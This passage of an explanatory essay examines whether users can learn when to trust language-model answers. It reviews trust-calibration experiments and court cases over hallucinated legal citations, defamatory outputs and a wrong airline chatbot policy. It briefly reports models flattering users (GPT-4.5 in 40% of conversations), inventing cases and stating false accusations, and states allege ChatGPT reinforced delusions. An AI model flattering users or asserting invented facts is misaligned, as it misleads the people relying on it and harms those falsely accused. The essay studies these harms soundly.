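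Some of these changes in confidence were mistaken. People who had seen Llama-2 70B, a model from Meta, work out an economic quantity became more confident that it could solve a plain arithmetic problem, but it could not. The model also correctly tracked one player's changes of position in a football match, then failed a nearly identical question.

Vafa and colleagues used BERT's estimates to score eight models on how well people's expectations matched the models' results. The score rewards expecting a right answer and doubting a wrong one. When the two counted equally, GPT-4 came first with 0.569, and Alpaca, one of the smallest models, came last with 0.466. When doubting a wrong answer counted 99 times as much, which suits someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure of it, Alpaca came first with 0.392 and GPT-4 last with 0.379. The researchers conclude that when mistakes have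 serious consequences, more capable models can do worse on the questions people choose to give them, because short interactions leave people overconfident.

The calculus example shows that this can happen, but the scores are weaker evidence that it does. At the highest weight, only 1.3 points separate the eight models, on a sample of 500 pairs of questions. The score also adjusts for how often each model is wrong, so GPT-4 gets no credit for making fewer mistakes. It mostly measures how much people would have doubted the answers that turned out to be wrong. On average they would have given those answers a little over a 60% chance of being right, whichever model had produced them. All eight models are now old, but this result is more about people than about models, and it fits what later studies have found.

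People also seem to assume that an AI has one general level of ability. In January 2023, for *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI*, Kelly, Kumar and colleagues (2023) had 203 people answer 16 sets of 12 trivia questions on art history, video games, cities and mathematics. After each set, people estimated their own score and that of a partner, who was another person or a language model. The researchers matched the two kinds of partner for accuracy on each topic. Without feedback, people expected an AI partner to get 3.0 more questions right per set than they had themselves, and a human partner to get 0.8 more.

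Two thirds of the participants saw the partner's real score after every set. Their estimates improved over the first four to six sets and then changed little. They noticed some differences between topics, but they expected an AI that was good or bad at one topic to be similar at the others, much more than they expected this of another person. When a weak AI did badly overall, people lowered their estimates for all four topics, including mathematics and video games, where their first estimates had already been too low. After 192 scored answers, they still did not know accurately what the AI was good at, which is what Pichai asks users to learn. They could earn a bonus of up to $2 for estimating the partner's scores well, but they saw only a total for each set, not which answers were wrong.

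### Learning with and without feedback

The most direct test of whether people learn from a model's record is recent. Jones, Wong and colleagues (2026), in *Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?*, ran four experiments with the same basic procedure:

1. Participants answered 30 two-option questions on physics, probability, logic and general knowledge, and said how confident they were. The questions were hard, and students got about half of them right.
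2. They discussed four of these questions, for up to five minutes each, with a language model that argued for an assigned answer. Depending on the group, the model was right all four times, twice or never.
3. After each conversation they answered again. Some groups then saw the correct answer, and others did not.
4. They discussed a fifth question, on which the model always disagreed with them. The researchers recorded how many people switched to its answer.

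The table gives the share who switched on that last question, according to the model's record on the first four:

| Experiment | Feedback | Always right | Half right | Always wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
| 3 | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

With feedback, people relied less on a model that had misled them, but without it, the model's record made no detectable difference. The figures in Experiment 3 favored the bad model, 48% to 38%, but that gap is well within what chance would produce among 97 people.

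The rates vary so much because the experiments used different final questions. In the first two, the researchers picked a question on which the participant had felt unsure. In the third, they picked the one the participant had answered correctly with the most confidence (95% on average), and the model always argued for the wrong answer. Among participants who had learned from feedback that a helpful model was reliable, 67% gave up their correct answer to follow it, compared with 38% of those who had received no feedback.

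People who disagreed with an adviser that had been right four times out of four had good reason to give way, because across the experiments 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong. But their decision to do so shows a limit to what users can learn from a good record. Real products are much more like the adviser that is right four times and then wrong than like the one that is always wrong, and a user who has correctly learned that a model is usually right can still be misled by its next error.

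Trust also mostly started high and fell when feedback exposed errors. Jones and colleagues had expected people to begin warily and to trust a model more as it proved reliable. In Experiment 4, which also used human advisers, a language model persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any track record. Human advisers persuaded 50%.

People sometimes noticed errors but did not act on them. In the early conversations of Experiment 2, where nobody received feedback, people who disagreed with the always-wrong model switched to its answer 53% of the time, compared with 83% for the always-right one, so they must have sensed that some of its arguments were bad. Yet on the last question they followed both models equally. In Experiment 1, people with feedback rated the always-wrong model's reliability at 2.5 out of 7, but 61% of them still took its final answer.

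The design is artificial in ways that could make people seem either worse or better at spotting errors than they are in ordinary use. OpenAI's GPT-4.5, and GPT-5 in the last experiment, had instructions to persuade people of assigned answers, so the rates in the table do not show how often people accept ordinary mistakes, which models have no instructions to defend. Participants earned nothing for being right. Most were students at one US university, and they had five short conversations in one sitting. Someone who uses a model for a year might notice signs that they missed. But an adviser that is wrong every time should be the easiest kind to detect, and people without feedback had not detected it after four questions. A model that is wrong once in twenty answers would give them far fewer errors to notice. The comparison between people with and without feedback is the strongest part of the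 evidence, because in Experiment 3 the researchers assigned feedback at random and everyone used the same model.

A user's impression of having been helped is a poor substitute for feedback. *Diagnostic reasoning with and without AI* studied 185 medical students who ranked possible diagnoses before and after using AI. Accuracy rose for 65 of them and fell for 26. Both groups rated the AI as more influential than did students whose accuracy had not changed, but their ratings did not show whether that influence had helped or hurt.

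### What regular users have learned

Use alone may not teach people to spot errors. In *Evaluating Engineering Students' Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions* (Deutsch and Oca, 2026), 38 students judged four physics solutions by GPT-5.1, two right and two wrong. Students who used AI more often judged fewer of the solutions correctly (a rank correlation of −0.364, where 0 means no relationship and −1 a perfect inverse one).

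The heavy users may have done worse because they were too suspicious, rather than because use had made them trust AI blindly. The students rejected 92% of the wrong solutions, and 16 of their 22 misjudgements were rejections of correct ones. Another possible explanation is that weaker students use AI more. The study covered few students and solutions, so it shows only that frequent use had not visibly taught anyone to judge better.

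Most users know that errors happen. Duke University Libraries reports a 2025 survey in which 94% of the university's students believed that AI's accuracy varies significantly between subjects. In the same survey, 90% wanted tools to be clearer about their limits, which suggests that they knew accuracy varies without knowing where it is low.

In *Calibrated Trust in Dealing with LLM Hallucinations*, Ryser, Allwein and Schlippe (2025) asked 192 people in German-speaking countries how errors had affected them. About two thirds of those who used language models had encountered a hallucination. Trust had stayed the same for 49%, dropped slightly for 20% and dropped a lot for 31%. Some of the last group lost trust during the survey, when they saw its example of a hallucination. Only 11% described adjusting their trust to the situation. One of them trusted the information completely if a mistake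 was acceptable, but "if it has to be correct, then it's more like 70-80%".

Ryser and colleagues call this calibration, which overstates it, because a model does not become less accurate when the question matters more. This user may have meant only that it makes sense to check important answers more carefully. Few of the survey responses that Ryser and colleagues quote describe trusting the model more on subjects where it is more accurate. The survey also relies on self-reports, and Jones and colleagues found that people could rate a model sensibly but still not behave sensibly.

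### Teaching people to use the tools

The best-known experiment on instruction was run at Boston Consulting Group in 2023. In *Navigating the Jagged Technological Frontier*, Dell'Acqua, McFowland and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned 758 consultants to work without AI, with GPT-4, or with GPT-4 after a prompting overview, which used videos and documents to explain and illustrate how to use the tool effectively. The "jagged frontier" is the boundary of what AI can do, which is uneven in that two tasks that look equally hard to a consultant may fall on opposite sides of it.

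About half of the consultants developed and marketed an idea for a shoe, a task GPT-4 could do well. Graders scored the work of consultants with GPT-4 alone 29.9% higher than work done without AI, and the work of those who also had the instructional overview 33.9% higher.

The other half had to advise a chief executive on which of a company's brands had the most potential for growth. A spreadsheet seemed to contain everything they needed, but interviews with company insiders included details that changed the answer. The researchers had designed the task so that GPT-4, given the instructions and materials, would get it wrong.

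| Group | Correct recommendation | Average time | Graders' score for coherence, out of 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 84.5% | 38 minutes | 5.9 |
| GPT-4 | 70.6% | 31 minutes | 6.9 |
| GPT-4 and prompting overview | 60.0% | 26 minutes | 7.3 |

The consultants who had received instruction did worst. The difference between the two AI groups is significant only at the 10% level, so the overview they were given may not have done harm, but it clearly did not protect them from mistakes. They also spent less time on the task than the other AI group, and the evidence for that difference is stronger. Graders who did not know the right answer found the AI-assisted recommendations more coherent and persuasive, even when the recommendations were wrong, so a manager reading them would have had little warning of the errors.

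This is a single task, and a current model might well solve it. But although a newer model could handle more tasks, users would still have no sign of where its abilities end. The consultants knew the work, and their employer hires only about 1% of applicants, yet they could not tell that the task was beyond the model. The overview taught prompting, and the results suggest that people can get better at prompting without getting better at knowing when to set the model's answer aside.

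*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial with 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training on what language models can do, how to prompt them and how to evaluate their output critically. Each doctor diagnosed six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT. For half of the doctors, the researchers put deliberate errors into the recommendations for three of the cases. According to NEJM Clinician, about 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the recommendations.

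Doctors given sound recommendations scored 84.9% for their diagnostic reasoning, and doctors given the flawed set scored 73.3%. Only three of the six cases contained errors, so if the second group did as well as the first on the other three, it averaged about 62% on the flawed ones. The trial shows that 20 hours of training does not make doctors immune to flawed recommendations. It cannot show whether the training helped, because there was no untrained group.

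In trials with a comparison group, teaching changed some behaviour. In *Teaching Students to Question the Machine* (2026), students who had taken a workshop were less willing to accept the prompts suggested to them in a science task. When they did accept a vague prompt, they asked a follow-up question 59.2% of the time, compared with 27.9% for other students. The results on judging answers are less clear. Both groups judged more accurately when the prompt was specific, and the difference was larger among the workshop students, but this doesn't show that they judged better with both kinds of prompt.

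*The Hidden Cost of Contextual Sycophancy* (Koyuturk, Guidotti and Ognibene, 2026) examines how users' mistakes get into a model's advice. A user who states a wrong ranking may get much the same ranking back, which makes it seem confirmed. Teaching people about AI and prompting reduced this direct mirroring and improved the advice they received, but their mistakes still carried over into it. The improvement came from better questions, so users would benefit even if they had learned nothing about when to trust the answers.

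*AI literacy*, the usual name for what such courses teach, can also rise without trust becoming more selective. *Train Yourself as an LLM* (2026) had people play the part of a language model going through its training. Afterwards they reported higher AI literacy than a control group (55.2 against 51.4 on the researchers' scale). Their trust in AI fell from 5.13 to 4.70, but it fell nearly as much, from 4.91 to 4.54, in the control group, whose materials also discussed the limits of AI. Hearing about the limits seems to lower trust in everything about equally.

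### Warnings, and interfaces that make users answer first

A warning such as "AI can make mistakes" has the same fault as a general fall in trust. Suppose that 10 of a model's 100 answers are wrong, and that a warning makes a user reject one answer in five without making them better at spotting the wrong ones. The user rejects 2 wrong answers and 18 right ones. A warning that makes the user check those 20 answers instead is more useful, but the user still has to make 20 checks to catch 2 errors.

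In practice, warnings may change behaviour even less. Liao and Sundar tested a small warning icon on health advice, and it did not lower trust. Jones and colleagues told every participant that the adviser might be wrong and that they should think critically about its advice. Because everyone received this warning, the experiments cannot show what effect it had, but even with it, 89% of people followed a model that had been wrong four times out of four.

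More specific information might work better. *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) points out that a benchmark score of 85% means little to an everyday user, and suggests plain reports on how a model can be expected to behave. These could correct the mistaken generalisations that Vafa and colleagues describe. For example, if a report said that a chatbot often gives English rules to people in Wales, an advice worker would know what to look up. Such reports would help only if they were updated as the model changed and people read them.

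Other researchers have tried to change how people decide whether to accept an AI's advice. *Framing an AI with Values Reduces AI Reliance in AI-supported Writing Tasks* (2026) reviews several such designs, including ones that delay the AI's advice and ones that ask people to decide for themselves first. It concludes that explaining the AI's recommendations is not enough on its own to reduce over-reliance. Designs that force people to think are more promising. A 2021 paper by Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos reports that such "cognitive forcing functions" can reduce over-reliance.

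However, answering first doesn't guarantee that users will know when to trust the model. Everyone in Jones and colleagues' experiments had committed to an answer before talking to the model. *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026) compared 46 physicians' answers before and after help from a language model. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. But when a physician had been right and the model was wrong, the physician kept the right answer only 64.6% of the time.

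When a physician judged that a cited source supported the model's answer, the chance of adopting correct advice rose from 34% to 77%, but the chance of resisting incorrect advice fell from 92% to 35%. Trusting answers that a source supports was a reasonable rule, since most guidance tells people to look for such support, but it made the physicians more willing to accept good and bad advice alike. Neither this study nor Jones and colleagues' had a group that saw the model's answer first, so both leave open whether people would have done worse under that condition.

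### Why people check less as errors become rarer

*Automation complacency* is the tendency to check a system less as its errors become rarer. Researchers were familiar with it before language models existed. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) describes a 2010 review by Parasuraman and Manzey, who drew on studies of automated aids in aviation, medicine and the military. They attributed complacency to how people divide their attention, and gave the same explanation for *automation bias*, the habit of adopting a system's advice without verifying it independently. Checking takes attention away from other work, so people shift their attention to wherever it seems to be needed.

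Suppose someone gets 40 answers a week from a model, checks 8 of them, and catches every error in those 8. They will find an error about every nine days if 10% of the answers are wrong, but only about every three months if 1% are. Every check in between confirms the answer, so it is natural to start skipping checks.

Checking less is partly sensible when errors are rare, because each check is less likely to find one. But if a user stops checking and an update then makes the model worse at some kind of question, the user won't notice the change. Better models therefore create a difficulty for the view that users can learn the tool, because users find out less about where a model makes errors as those errors become rarer.

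Experience can also mislead users who keep checking. Kelley and colleagues found that some people check when an answer looks suspicious. These users never learn about the errors that looked fine, and will probably remember those answers as correct. If 10 answers in 100 are wrong and a user notices 2, the model will seem to be right 98% of the time, and another hundred answers will seem to confirm that rate.

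*Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found signs of the same competition for attention among trained pathologists. They relied more on an AI's suggestions when they were short of time and when they felt more confident in their decisions. Professional experience seemed to reduce their reliance. Time pressure is normal in jobs where people use language models to save time, so laboratory studies that let people work at their own pace may overstate how well users judge when to trust a model.

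### When learning works

The evidence suggests that people can learn when to trust a model under four conditions:

1. Feedback comes soon and from outside the model. In Jones and colleagues' experiments it came at once, after every answer, and nobody had reason to doubt it. Everyday feedback is seldom as good. Someone whose job application fails will not know whether to blame the chatbot's advice.
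2. The tasks are similar and recur often. Kelly and colleagues' participants could not form an accurate picture of four topics from 192 answers, and Vafa and colleagues found people misjudging questions that closely resembled ones they had seen.
3. The model stays the same. Jones and colleagues ran into this themselves, because OpenAI withdrew GPT-4.5 before their last experiment. On comparable questions, GPT-4.5 had flattered people in 40% of conversations, and its replacement, GPT-5, did so in 8%. A user who had learned to be wary of flattery would have needed a new rule.
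4. The user already knows something about the subject. In Jones and colleagues' pooled results, people who were right but only 50% sure gave way to a false answer about 82% of the time, and people who were right and 90% sure about 60% of the time. Rating oneself as an expert made no difference, though only 3% of the ratings were "advanced".

Few uses meet all of these conditions. Updates make the third temporary for everyone, and the others vary with the work:

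| Use | Prompt feedback | Similar tasks | Knowledge of the subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| A programmer runs code that a model wrote | Yes, for faults that tests reveal | Often | Yes |
| An adviser at a charity answers clients' questions | Only if someone checks | Yes | Some |
| A consultant recommends a strategy | Late, and hard to interpret | Seldom | Yes |
| A patient asks about a new diagnosis | Rarely in time to help | No | Little |

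Willison's success with models belongs in the first row, which may be why it has been hard to copy elsewhere. The patient in the last row may become good at asking questions and checking sources, but can't learn from experience how far to trust a model about an illness they have had for a week.

People in the second row can create the feedback they lack. The volunteer in Wales who tested a chatbot on past cases could keep a log once the charity starts using it:

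1. Before looking anything up, note whether the answer seems good enough to pass on.
2. Pick one answer in five at random and check it against official guidance. Check suspicious answers as well, but record them separately, so that they do not distort the error rate.
3. Write down the kind of question, the result and the version of the model.
4. Compare the notes with the results once a month.

Suppose the charity gets 200 answers in a month and the volunteer checks 40 of them at random. The volunteer would have passed along 30 of these, of which 3 were wrong, and had doubts about the other 10, of which 1 was wrong. The error rate is 10% in both groups, so the volunteer's doubts show no sign so far of identifying errors, though 10 answers are too few to be sure. If all 4 errors concerned rules that had changed that year, the volunteer can look up every answer about such rules and check fewer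 of the others. The random checks should continue even after a month without errors, in case an update has changed the model.

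## Who is responsible when a wrong answer is believed

If the volunteer in Wales passes on an outdated rule and nobody catches it, the client loses money first. The client could then blame the charity, which could blame the company that made the chatbot. The learn-the-tool view tends to leave the loss with whoever relied on the answer, while the structural view tends to put it on the maker. Courts have ruled both ways, depending largely on the role in which the person relied on the answer.

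### Lawyers who file invented cases

Roberto Mata sued the airline Avianca over a knee injury. Avianca replied that he had sued too late, and Mata's lawyers responded by citing court decisions that did not exist. *Opinion and Order on Sanctions* (2023), from the US District Court for the Southern District of New York, describes how this happened. Steven Schwartz, a litigator with about 30 years' experience, had never used ChatGPT before and thought it was a "super search engine". He first told it to argue that the airline's bankruptcy had paused the deadline for suing. He then asked for supporting cases, and later for more, and ChatGPT made them up. His colleague Peter LoDuca signed the filing after reading it for style.

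Schwartz knew of free websites where anyone can enter a citation and read the decision. He looked for one of the cases, *Varghese*, and couldn't find it. When the court demanded copies, the lawyers still filed an excerpt of *Varghese* that ChatGPT had written. The judge, P. Kevin Castel, called its legal analysis "gibberish". The excerpt begins as a claim over one man's death and turns into another man's complaint about an overbooked flight.

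In *Mata v. Avianca, Inc.* (2023), Judge Castel saw nothing inherently improper in using a reliable AI tool. But a federal rule, Rule 11, requires anyone who signs a court filing to make a reasonable inquiry first. Castel imposed a joint $5,000 penalty on the two lawyers and their firm after finding that the lawyers had not only failed to check but had also acted in bad faith by avoiding the truth and misleading the court. He wrote that the record would have looked quite different if they had admitted the mistake early.

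Willison guessed at the time that the publicity would "inoculate a lot of lawyers". Two years later, in *AI Hallucination Cases* (2025), he called that guess naive. Damien Charlotin, a French lawyer and data scientist, keeps a database of court decisions about material invented by AI. The Decoder's *Lawyers submitted AI-generated fake legal content* put the total at 129 cases from 12 countries in spring 2025. By 10 October 2026 it had reached 2,184, including 1,492 in the United States, according to Vaquill AI (2026).

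That is a 17-fold rise in about a year and a half, but nobody knows how many filings lawyers prepared with AI in that time, so the share that went wrong may have fallen. Judges and opponents have also learned to look for fake citations, and Charlotin counts only those that a court has dealt with. Some of the offenders are people representing themselves, who are also bound by Rule 11. Still, the total shows that a clear duty and public punishment have not stopped an error that a two-minute search would catch.

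That search is still necessary with a specialist product. The UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* cites a finding by Magesh and others that legal research tools hallucinated 17% to 33% of the time, even though they retrieve real documents. It also notes a 2026 change to one court's rules that requires filings to include verification that the authorities they cite exist.

The duty on lawyers is easy to defend, because most of the harm from a fake case falls on people who never used the model. Castel's list includes the opponent who spends money exposing it, the court that loses time, and the client whose lawyer fails to make real arguments. A lawyer who could blame ChatGPT would have little reason to protect them.

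### A reader who had been warned

Warnings and a sceptical reader helped OpenAI win a defamation case. According to Loeb & Loeb's *Walters v. OpenAI, L.L.C* (2025), ChatGPT falsely told a journalist, Frederick Riehl, that the radio host Mark Walters had been accused of embezzling from a gun-rights organisation. Walters sued, and a Georgia judge, Tracie Cason, dismissed the claim without a trial.

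Riehl was unusually well placed to doubt the answer. Goldman reports in *ChatGPT Defeats Defamation Lawsuit Over Hallucination* that Riehl sat on the organisation's board, knew that such systems hallucinate and had seen OpenAI's disclaimers. Riehl also knew that this version's information ended before the lawsuit it was supposed to summarise was filed, and worked out within 90 minutes that the accusation was invented. MLex's *US judge hands win to OpenAI, finding Georgia radio host wasn't defamed* (2025) quotes Cason as saying that ChatGPT had "repeatedly warned" Riehl that it could be inaccurate. Cason concluded that a reasonable reader in Riehl's position could not have taken the output for fact.

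This part of the decision concerns a reader in Riehl's position, so it is narrower than a general rule that warnings protect the maker. Someone who knew nothing of Walters, had never heard of a training cut-off and skimmed past the disclaimer would not have been in that position.

Cason's other ground applies more broadly. Walters's lawyer argued that a prudent person would not release a system that makes up false statements about people. Cason answered that knowing errors are possible does not by itself make a publisher negligent, the ABA Journal reports. The judge also cited the opinion of OpenAI's expert that the company leads the industry in reducing errors, and credited the company for its extensive warnings to users.

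Cason is right that knowing you will sometimes make mistakes is not negligence. If it were, no newspaper could operate. The comparison with the industry is weaker support, because if every company's model invents accusations, the company with the best model will look careful however often it does so. Relying on warnings is also questionable. In the experiments, general warnings did little to change what people believed, so a disclaimer can protect a company in court while doing almost nothing for the reader.

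### A summary in Google's own words

A Munich court gave readers' caution much less weight in Google's favour. Two related publishing companies complained that an AI Overview had tied them to scams. The overview appeared when someone searched for the company's name with the German word for a scam, which Google's autocomplete suggested. The Munich Regional Court I's *Final Judgment* (2026), dated 28 May, describes an answer that opened by confirming the suspicion ("Yes, ..."), listed the features of the alleged fraud and advised readers what to do. Its leading source was a law firm's article about a different business, which did not mention the publishers. The publishers complained to Google on 2 February, and a search on 10 February still produced much the same text.

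Google argued in its legal defence that it was only showing what other websites contained. It added that sensible users could follow the links and knew they had to, because nobody should trust AI-generated information blindly, which was also Pichai's advice to the public.

The court accepted that this might be true of users but said it made no difference. Whoever makes a statement is generally still responsible for it even if further research would refute it. German courts already apply this rule to magazine covers. If a headline makes sense by itself, the publisher is responsible for it, even though a careful reader would have turned to the article. An Overview also makes sense by itself, and these two contained no hint that they might be unreliable, so users had no particular reason to check. The judges added that the feature would lose much of its value if everyone had to treat it as unreliable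 and open every link.

That last point is the strongest in the ruling. Google promotes the Overview as a way to save time, but readers lose that saving if they do what Google's lawyers said they should.

The court had two further reasons for holding Google directly responsible. Google alone controls the AI and its algorithms. And if Google were not liable for a claim that appears on none of the linked pages, nobody would be, because the publishers could hardly sue websites that had never made it. The court notes in the official text, LG München I (2026), that German law did not require the publishers to prove Google was at fault. This differs greatly from Georgia, where Walters lost partly for failing to show negligence.

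The outcome was less drastic than some coverage suggested. The court issued a preliminary injunction, with fines of up to €250,000 if Google repeats the claims. It rejected part of the publishers' request and awarded no damages. Because these publishers had complained, the court did not decide whether Google's duty to examine an Overview begins only after a complaint. In *Who Speaks When the Algorithm Speaks?*, Vetrugno (2026) considers the falsehood ordinary but says the theory of liability is unusual. SKW Schwarz, a German law firm, compares the ruling with a second German decision that took a different approach, and reads both as depending on whether people would understand the output as the provider's own statement.

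According to Techdirt's *German Court Says Google Is Liable For False Claims* (2026), Google has announced an appeal and says that the overwhelming majority of Overviews are accurate. That may well be true, but it doesn't answer the complaint of a company that an inaccurate Overview has called a fraud. Techdirt also points out that an invented claim comes with no source to check. To catch the error in this case, the user would have had to open an article about another business and notice that it didn't mention the publishers.

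### A customer with no reason to check

After Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in November 2022, Moffatt asked the chatbot on Air Canada's website about reduced fares for bereaved travellers. It replied that a customer could fly first and apply within 90 days. Moffatt bought two tickets and applied, but Air Canada refused because its policy does not cover trips already taken. The chatbot's reply had linked to a page that stated the policy correctly.

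The Civil Resolution Tribunal, in *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024), decided for the customer. Air Canada had suggested, in effect, that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, which the tribunal called "a remarkable submission". The airline also argued that Moffatt could have found the right information elsewhere on the site. The tribunal replied that Air Canada had not explained why the other page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should have to check one part of a website against another. It awarded 650.88 Canadian dollars in damages, plus interest and fees. (The fares and taxes listed in the decision give a difference of 670.88 dollars, so two slips in addition seem to have cost Moffatt 20 dollars.)

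Schwartz had to check what he was told and Moffatt did not, because they had taken on different responsibilities. A lawyer vouches for a filing to a court, while a customer who asks a company about its own terms has vouched for nothing and has asked the one party that ought to know. The difference can't be explained by how hard it was to check, since Moffatt could have checked as easily as Schwartz, and arguably more easily, because the link was in the answer.

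However, the decision is a weak precedent. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, called it a low-level decision with only a superficial analysis of the problem. The tribunal found that Air Canada had not taken reasonable care to make its chatbot accurate, but did not say what reasonable care would have required. Air Canada never explained what kind of chatbot it was, and the conversation took place before the release of ChatGPT, so it may not have been a language model. The reasoning would still apply to a language model, because the tribunal thought it made no difference whether the words came from a chatbot or a static web page.

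### Selling the product as safe

On 14 October 2026 the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia sued OpenAI in their own state courts. They argue that the company designed ChatGPT to be agreeable so that people would trust it. According to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026), they say the company then abused that trust by reinforcing delusions, giving dangerous medical advice and helping users plan violence.

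The states are suing under consumer protection law, so their claims concern what OpenAI told the public as well as what ChatGPT told individual users. They contend that the harms were foreseeable and that OpenAI misled people into believing that it tested ChatGPT adequately, according to Fortune's *States sue OpenAI, saying it gives life to 'cyberhacking agents'* (2026). They want penalties, damages and orders to change how ChatGPT works, and some also want limits on self-improving models, as Xinhua's *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks* (2026) reports.

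OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections" but that "no system can be perfect". It also said it wanted to work with states on rules for the whole industry. It had introduced a version for teenagers in August, and Fortune notes that all of the allegations may predate that version. The states doubt that the current product is safer. No court has ruled on these claims. Many of them concern self-harm, violence and children, which raise different issues from a wrong fact. The complaint closest to the dispute over reliability is about medical advice to adults, which protections for teenagers do not address.

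Florida had sued in June. EPIC's *Florida Sues OpenAI and Sam Altman* (2026) summarises the state's claim that OpenAI marketed ChatGPT aggressively as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice. Florida relies partly on the broadcasters' test of news answers to show that the assurances were false. PPC Land reports that the complaint gives an error rate of about 45%, but that was the share of answers with any significant problem, including poor sourcing. Only 20% contained factual inaccuracies. Florida's point would still be sound with the 20% figure, and OpenAI's lawyers will presumably challenge its use of 45%.

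Suits of this kind could get around the difficulty in *Walters*. A claim about one false statement may fail because the person who read it was well informed, but what any single reader knew matters less if the complaint is that the company misdescribed its product to everyone.

### A duty to teach

European law has adopted the idea that people should learn the tool, but it makes organisations responsible for this. Since February 2025, Article 4 of the EU's AI Act has required organisations that supply AI systems, or use them in their work, to do their best to ensure that staff and others who operate the systems for them have enough "AI literacy". How much is enough depends on people's training and experience, the setting, and whom the system will affect.

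In its proposal for the Digital Omnibus, the package of amendments that took effect in July 2026, the European Commission sought to soften this duty on organisations by replacing it with a duty on itself and the member states to *encourage* such training. Whichever wording applies, it concerns people who use AI on an organisation's behalf. A hospital would therefore have a reason to train its doctors, but not patients who use AI at home.

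The Act also offers little to someone harmed by a wrong answer. The Munich court considered whether it applied to the publishers and concluded that it could give them only a complaint to a regulator, in addition to their rights under ordinary law. Even a well-run course may not achieve the aim of Article 4, because in the trials, training improved people's prompting more often than their judgement about when to trust an answer.

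### What each side knows and controls

The best argument for holding users responsible is that only they know what is at stake. The same question about a drug dose might come from a novelist or a nurse, and the model often cannot distinguish them. The user also decides whether to ask, whether to act on the answer and how long to spend checking it. This argument applies to a lawyer who opens ChatGPT to write a brief, but it is weaker for someone whose search engine returned an AI summary they didn't ask for. That person can scroll past the summary, but has already read the answer. People who saw wrong answers they had not requested did worse than people who never saw them.

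The maker knows things about a model that no user can find out. It can test the model on thousands of questions to learn how often it fails, while a volunteer might get through forty in an afternoon. The maker also decides whether the model guesses or declines to answer, and whether its answers sound sure. It earns more when people trust the product enough to keep using it. It can also foresee from published research that many users will believe a fluent answer without checking it. A maker that argues in court that users should have checked is therefore relying on behaviour it had good reason not to expect.

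One way to judge responsibility for an error is to ask who could prevent it more cheaply. Suppose that 50,000 people a month ask a chatbot about refunds for cancelled flights and all get the same wrong rule. If checking takes each of them £1 worth of time, they would spend £50,000 a month to guard against this one error, and more to check answers that turn out to be right. If the maker can find and correct the fault for £10,000, it should do so. Now suppose that one lawyer asks how an airline's bankruptcy affects a time limit in a treaty. The maker cannot anticipate that question, and the lawyer can look up the citation for about £1.

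On this reasoning the maker should be responsible for common errors and the user for rare ones with high stakes, but the maker also bears some responsibility for rare errors, at least where the model had some signal that it was guessing. The maker can prevent wrong answers to questions it didn't foresee by training the model to decline when unsure. The comparison of GPT-5-mini with and without an instruction to guess showed how many errors this can prevent.

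Putting the whole cost on either side would also create bad incentives. In the earlier example, a £4 check was worth making if a wrong answer would cost £500, but not if it would cost £50. If the maker had to repay 90% of a £500 loss, the user would have only £50 at risk, so a sensible user would stop checking. Full compensation would discourage the habits that the learn-the-tool view recommends. Courts can limit this effect by reducing the damages of people who were careless.

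If users bear all the losses from wrong answers, the maker loses its incentive to prevent them. Competition might restore that incentive, because people leave a product that misleads them, but only if they find out. Without feedback, the people in Jones and colleagues' experiments did not. Customers who don't know they were misled won't leave, so the pressure to improve has to come from something other than competition.

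The main objection to liability is that companies might withdraw useful services. Techdirt suggests that Google could respond by removing Overviews in Germany, and that chatbot companies, whose whole product is the generated answer, might leave any country whose courts followed the Munich ruling. It quotes the security expert Bruce Schneier's warning that companies may be unable to run AI lawyers and doctors at a profit. If a service is profitable only because other people bear the losses from its errors, its disappearance is not obviously a loss. But a company captures little of the benefit of its right answers. If it has to pay for each error and gains little from the other 97 answers in 100, it might withdraw a product that does far more good than harm. The risk is greatest where a court would award damages without fault. An order to stop repeating a particular falsehood, as in Munich,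 is a much lighter burden, and the judges there noted that Google had not shown that liability would make AI in search impossible.

### Cars, saws and chatbots

Language models, like cars and power tools, can hurt people who use them badly. We expect someone who owns a saw to learn to use it, and we don't consider the saw defective because it can cut a hand. On the learn-the-tool view, we should expect someone who uses a chatbot to learn to use it too.

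The law requires drivers to pass a test before they drive alone, but it also holds carmakers responsible for faults in the car. If a car's brakes failed without warning on one stop in fifty, the manufacturer could not defend itself by saying that drivers should learn when to trust them. An invented citation in a polished paragraph is more like that brake failure than like a driver taking a corner too fast, because nothing warns the reader that the citation is false.

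Practice also builds skill with a saw more reliably than it often does with a chatbot. A saw's blade is visibly sharp and cuts the same way every day, and a crooked cut is obvious at once. A chatbot's wrong answer looks like a right one, may never be discovered, and may come from a model that changed last week. The comparison is fairest when users get a quick, independent check on the result, as a carpenter does. Programmers who run the code and mathematicians who verify their proofs in Lean get such a check, so it is reasonable to hold them responsible for what they accept.

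A toolmaker also tells buyers what the tool is for. A saw comes with a list of materials it can cut, and someone who uses it on steel has ignored the instructions. A general chatbot accepts questions about steel, grief, pensions or chest pain, and usually tries to answer them. A company that offers a product to everyone for any purpose has to expect bereaved travellers and frightened patients among its users, and cannot design only for the habits of experienced programmers. If the company then says in small print not to rely on the answers, it withdraws much of what the rest of the product offers.

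A maker that wants its users to take more responsibility could offer a more limited tool. Gans's teaching assistant, for example, covers only one course. A company could also sell a legal tool only to lawyers and publish its error rates for each kind of task. It could then fairly expect the lawyers to check the tool's answers.

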